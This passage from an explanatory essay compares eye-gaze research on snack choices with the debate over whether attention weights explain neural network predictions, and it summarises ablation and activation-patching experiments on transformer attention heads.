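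This model explains the last-look effect and passes both tests that the older model failed. It also produces a gaze cascade. In each trial the eyes jump once to the chosen snack, but the jumps happen at different times, so averaging many trials creates a gradual rise. These successes are more impressive because the researchers fitted the model without gaze data. They also found that most people were even more likely to be looking at the chosen snack just after they pressed the key than just before, as expected if their eyes were still moving toward something they had already chosen.

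But looking time predicts choice more strongly in the data than in the new model. In trials with only two or three looks, people were also more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that first look was long. The model predicts no such link when people go on to look at the other snack, because that first look usually ends before they decide.

A combination of the two models still wrongly predicted that people would look longer at a chosen snack when the choice contradicted their ratings. The ratings may partly explain this error. If someone's taste changed between rating and choosing, a choice that seems to contradict a rating may match what they wanted when they chose. The researchers conclude that gaze before a response probably reflects processes both before and after the decision.

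This would also help explain why experiments that direct attention have such small effects. A model that treats all looking as a cause of the choice will overestimate the effect of gaze if some of the looking came after it. The experiments avoid that error because the researchers, not the participants' preferences, determine which option gets more attention.

### The dispute over attention weights

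In 2019, researchers began a similar argument about neural networks. Many papers at the time presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations of a network's answers. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention step that then combines the results.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they deleted the word, and usually found weak correlations. They then changed only the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different weights that left the output almost the same. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to an uninformative word without changing the network's prediction.

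Before a recurrent network applies attention, it mixes information from nearby words into each word's position. Suppose the three positions in "a waste of" have sentiment scores of −0.80, −0.90 and −0.85. If "waste" gets 80 percent of the weight and the other two get 10 percent each, the weighted average is −0.885. If "a" gets the 80 percent, the average is −0.815. The prediction is negative either way, but only because all three positions contain information about "waste". Deleting that word could change all three scores.

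In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the network's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it often left the decision the same. They then removed weights from the largest down until the decision changed. Ranking the weights by gradients instead, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, often changed the decision with fewer removals. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance.

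In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that inventing new attention weights for one text at a time does not show that a trained network would ever produce them. So they trained whole networks to give answers similar to the original network's, but with attention as different as possible. This was harder than altering the weights for single texts, but it still worked to some extent.

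Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the original weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network generally did better with the original weights than with those from the deliberately different networks. On some datasets, though, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so learned attention could explain little there. They also pointed out that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

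The three papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the output often does not depend on one particular set of attention weights. Serrano and Smith showed that the largest weights are often not the most important ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights can still contain information about the task.

### Blocking attention in current language models

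These results do not transfer directly to modern language models. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another, so the model could not use the rest of a text without it. The dispute is therefore now about which heads matter and which tokens they need to attend to.

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy facts from long documents and found that less than 5 percent of heads did most of the copying. When they switched those heads off, models often failed to find the fact or made one up. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm. In this case a pattern of attention identified heads that the models needed, and the evidence included a comparison with random heads, which a heat map doesn't provide.

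Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for the following sentences changed. In a second test, they had the model write a different sentence at that point and continue, to see whether it reached a different answer. The first test measures whether the model uses the sentence directly when it writes later ones. The second also includes indirect effects, because a different sentence can change everything the model writes after it.

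The 2026 experiments by Zhang and by Kim and colleagues suggest opposite conclusions. Retraining where a few heads attend corrected many errors, while masking heads in one model hardly changed its predictions on one dataset. Attention weights can cause a model's answer, and researchers can now often show where this happens, but they still can't identify those cases from the size of a weight alone.

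A model's attention can also follow a decision, as gaze can. If earlier layers already contain enough information to determine the answer, a later head might attend to a supporting word without affecting the result. Researchers can test this by blocking the head's attention to the word and checking whether the answer changes. Similarly, when a model writes "yes" and then gives its reasons, its attention while writing the reasons cannot have caused the answer.

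### What each intervention tests

Experiments on attention differ in what they change, and so in what they can establish.

| What researchers do | What they can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Record gaze or attention weights | Whether attention and the answer are related | Which one affects the other |
| Direct gaze with a cue | Whether drawing people towards an option changes their choices | Whether eye movements or covert attention caused the change |
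| Show one option for longer | Whether more viewing time changes choices | Whether attention or extra information caused the change |
| Replace attention weights | Whether the answer depends on those weights when everything else stays fixed | Whether the model would ever produce the new weights |
| Remove a head | Whether the model can manage without its contribution | Which token supplied the information |
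| Edit the input | Whether the answer depends on that word or part of the image | Which heads and layers carried the information |

An attention head can contribute to an answer even if removing the head leaves the answer unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, a later layer often compensated. A large effect can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers therefore often replace the head's output with its average output or its output on another text.

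Suppose a document gives a meeting's date as Tuesday in two places, and one attention head attends to the first. Deleting that mention may not change the model's answer, because the model can use the second. Removing the head may not change the answer either, because another head can read the date. In both cases, the head may still have contributed to the original answer. A better test is to run the model on a copy of the document with Friday in place of Tuesday, save that head's output, and insert it into the original run. If the answer changes to Friday, the head can carry the date to the answer. If the answer is still Tuesday, other heads may be supplying the original date, and researchers would need to replace the outputs of several heads at once.
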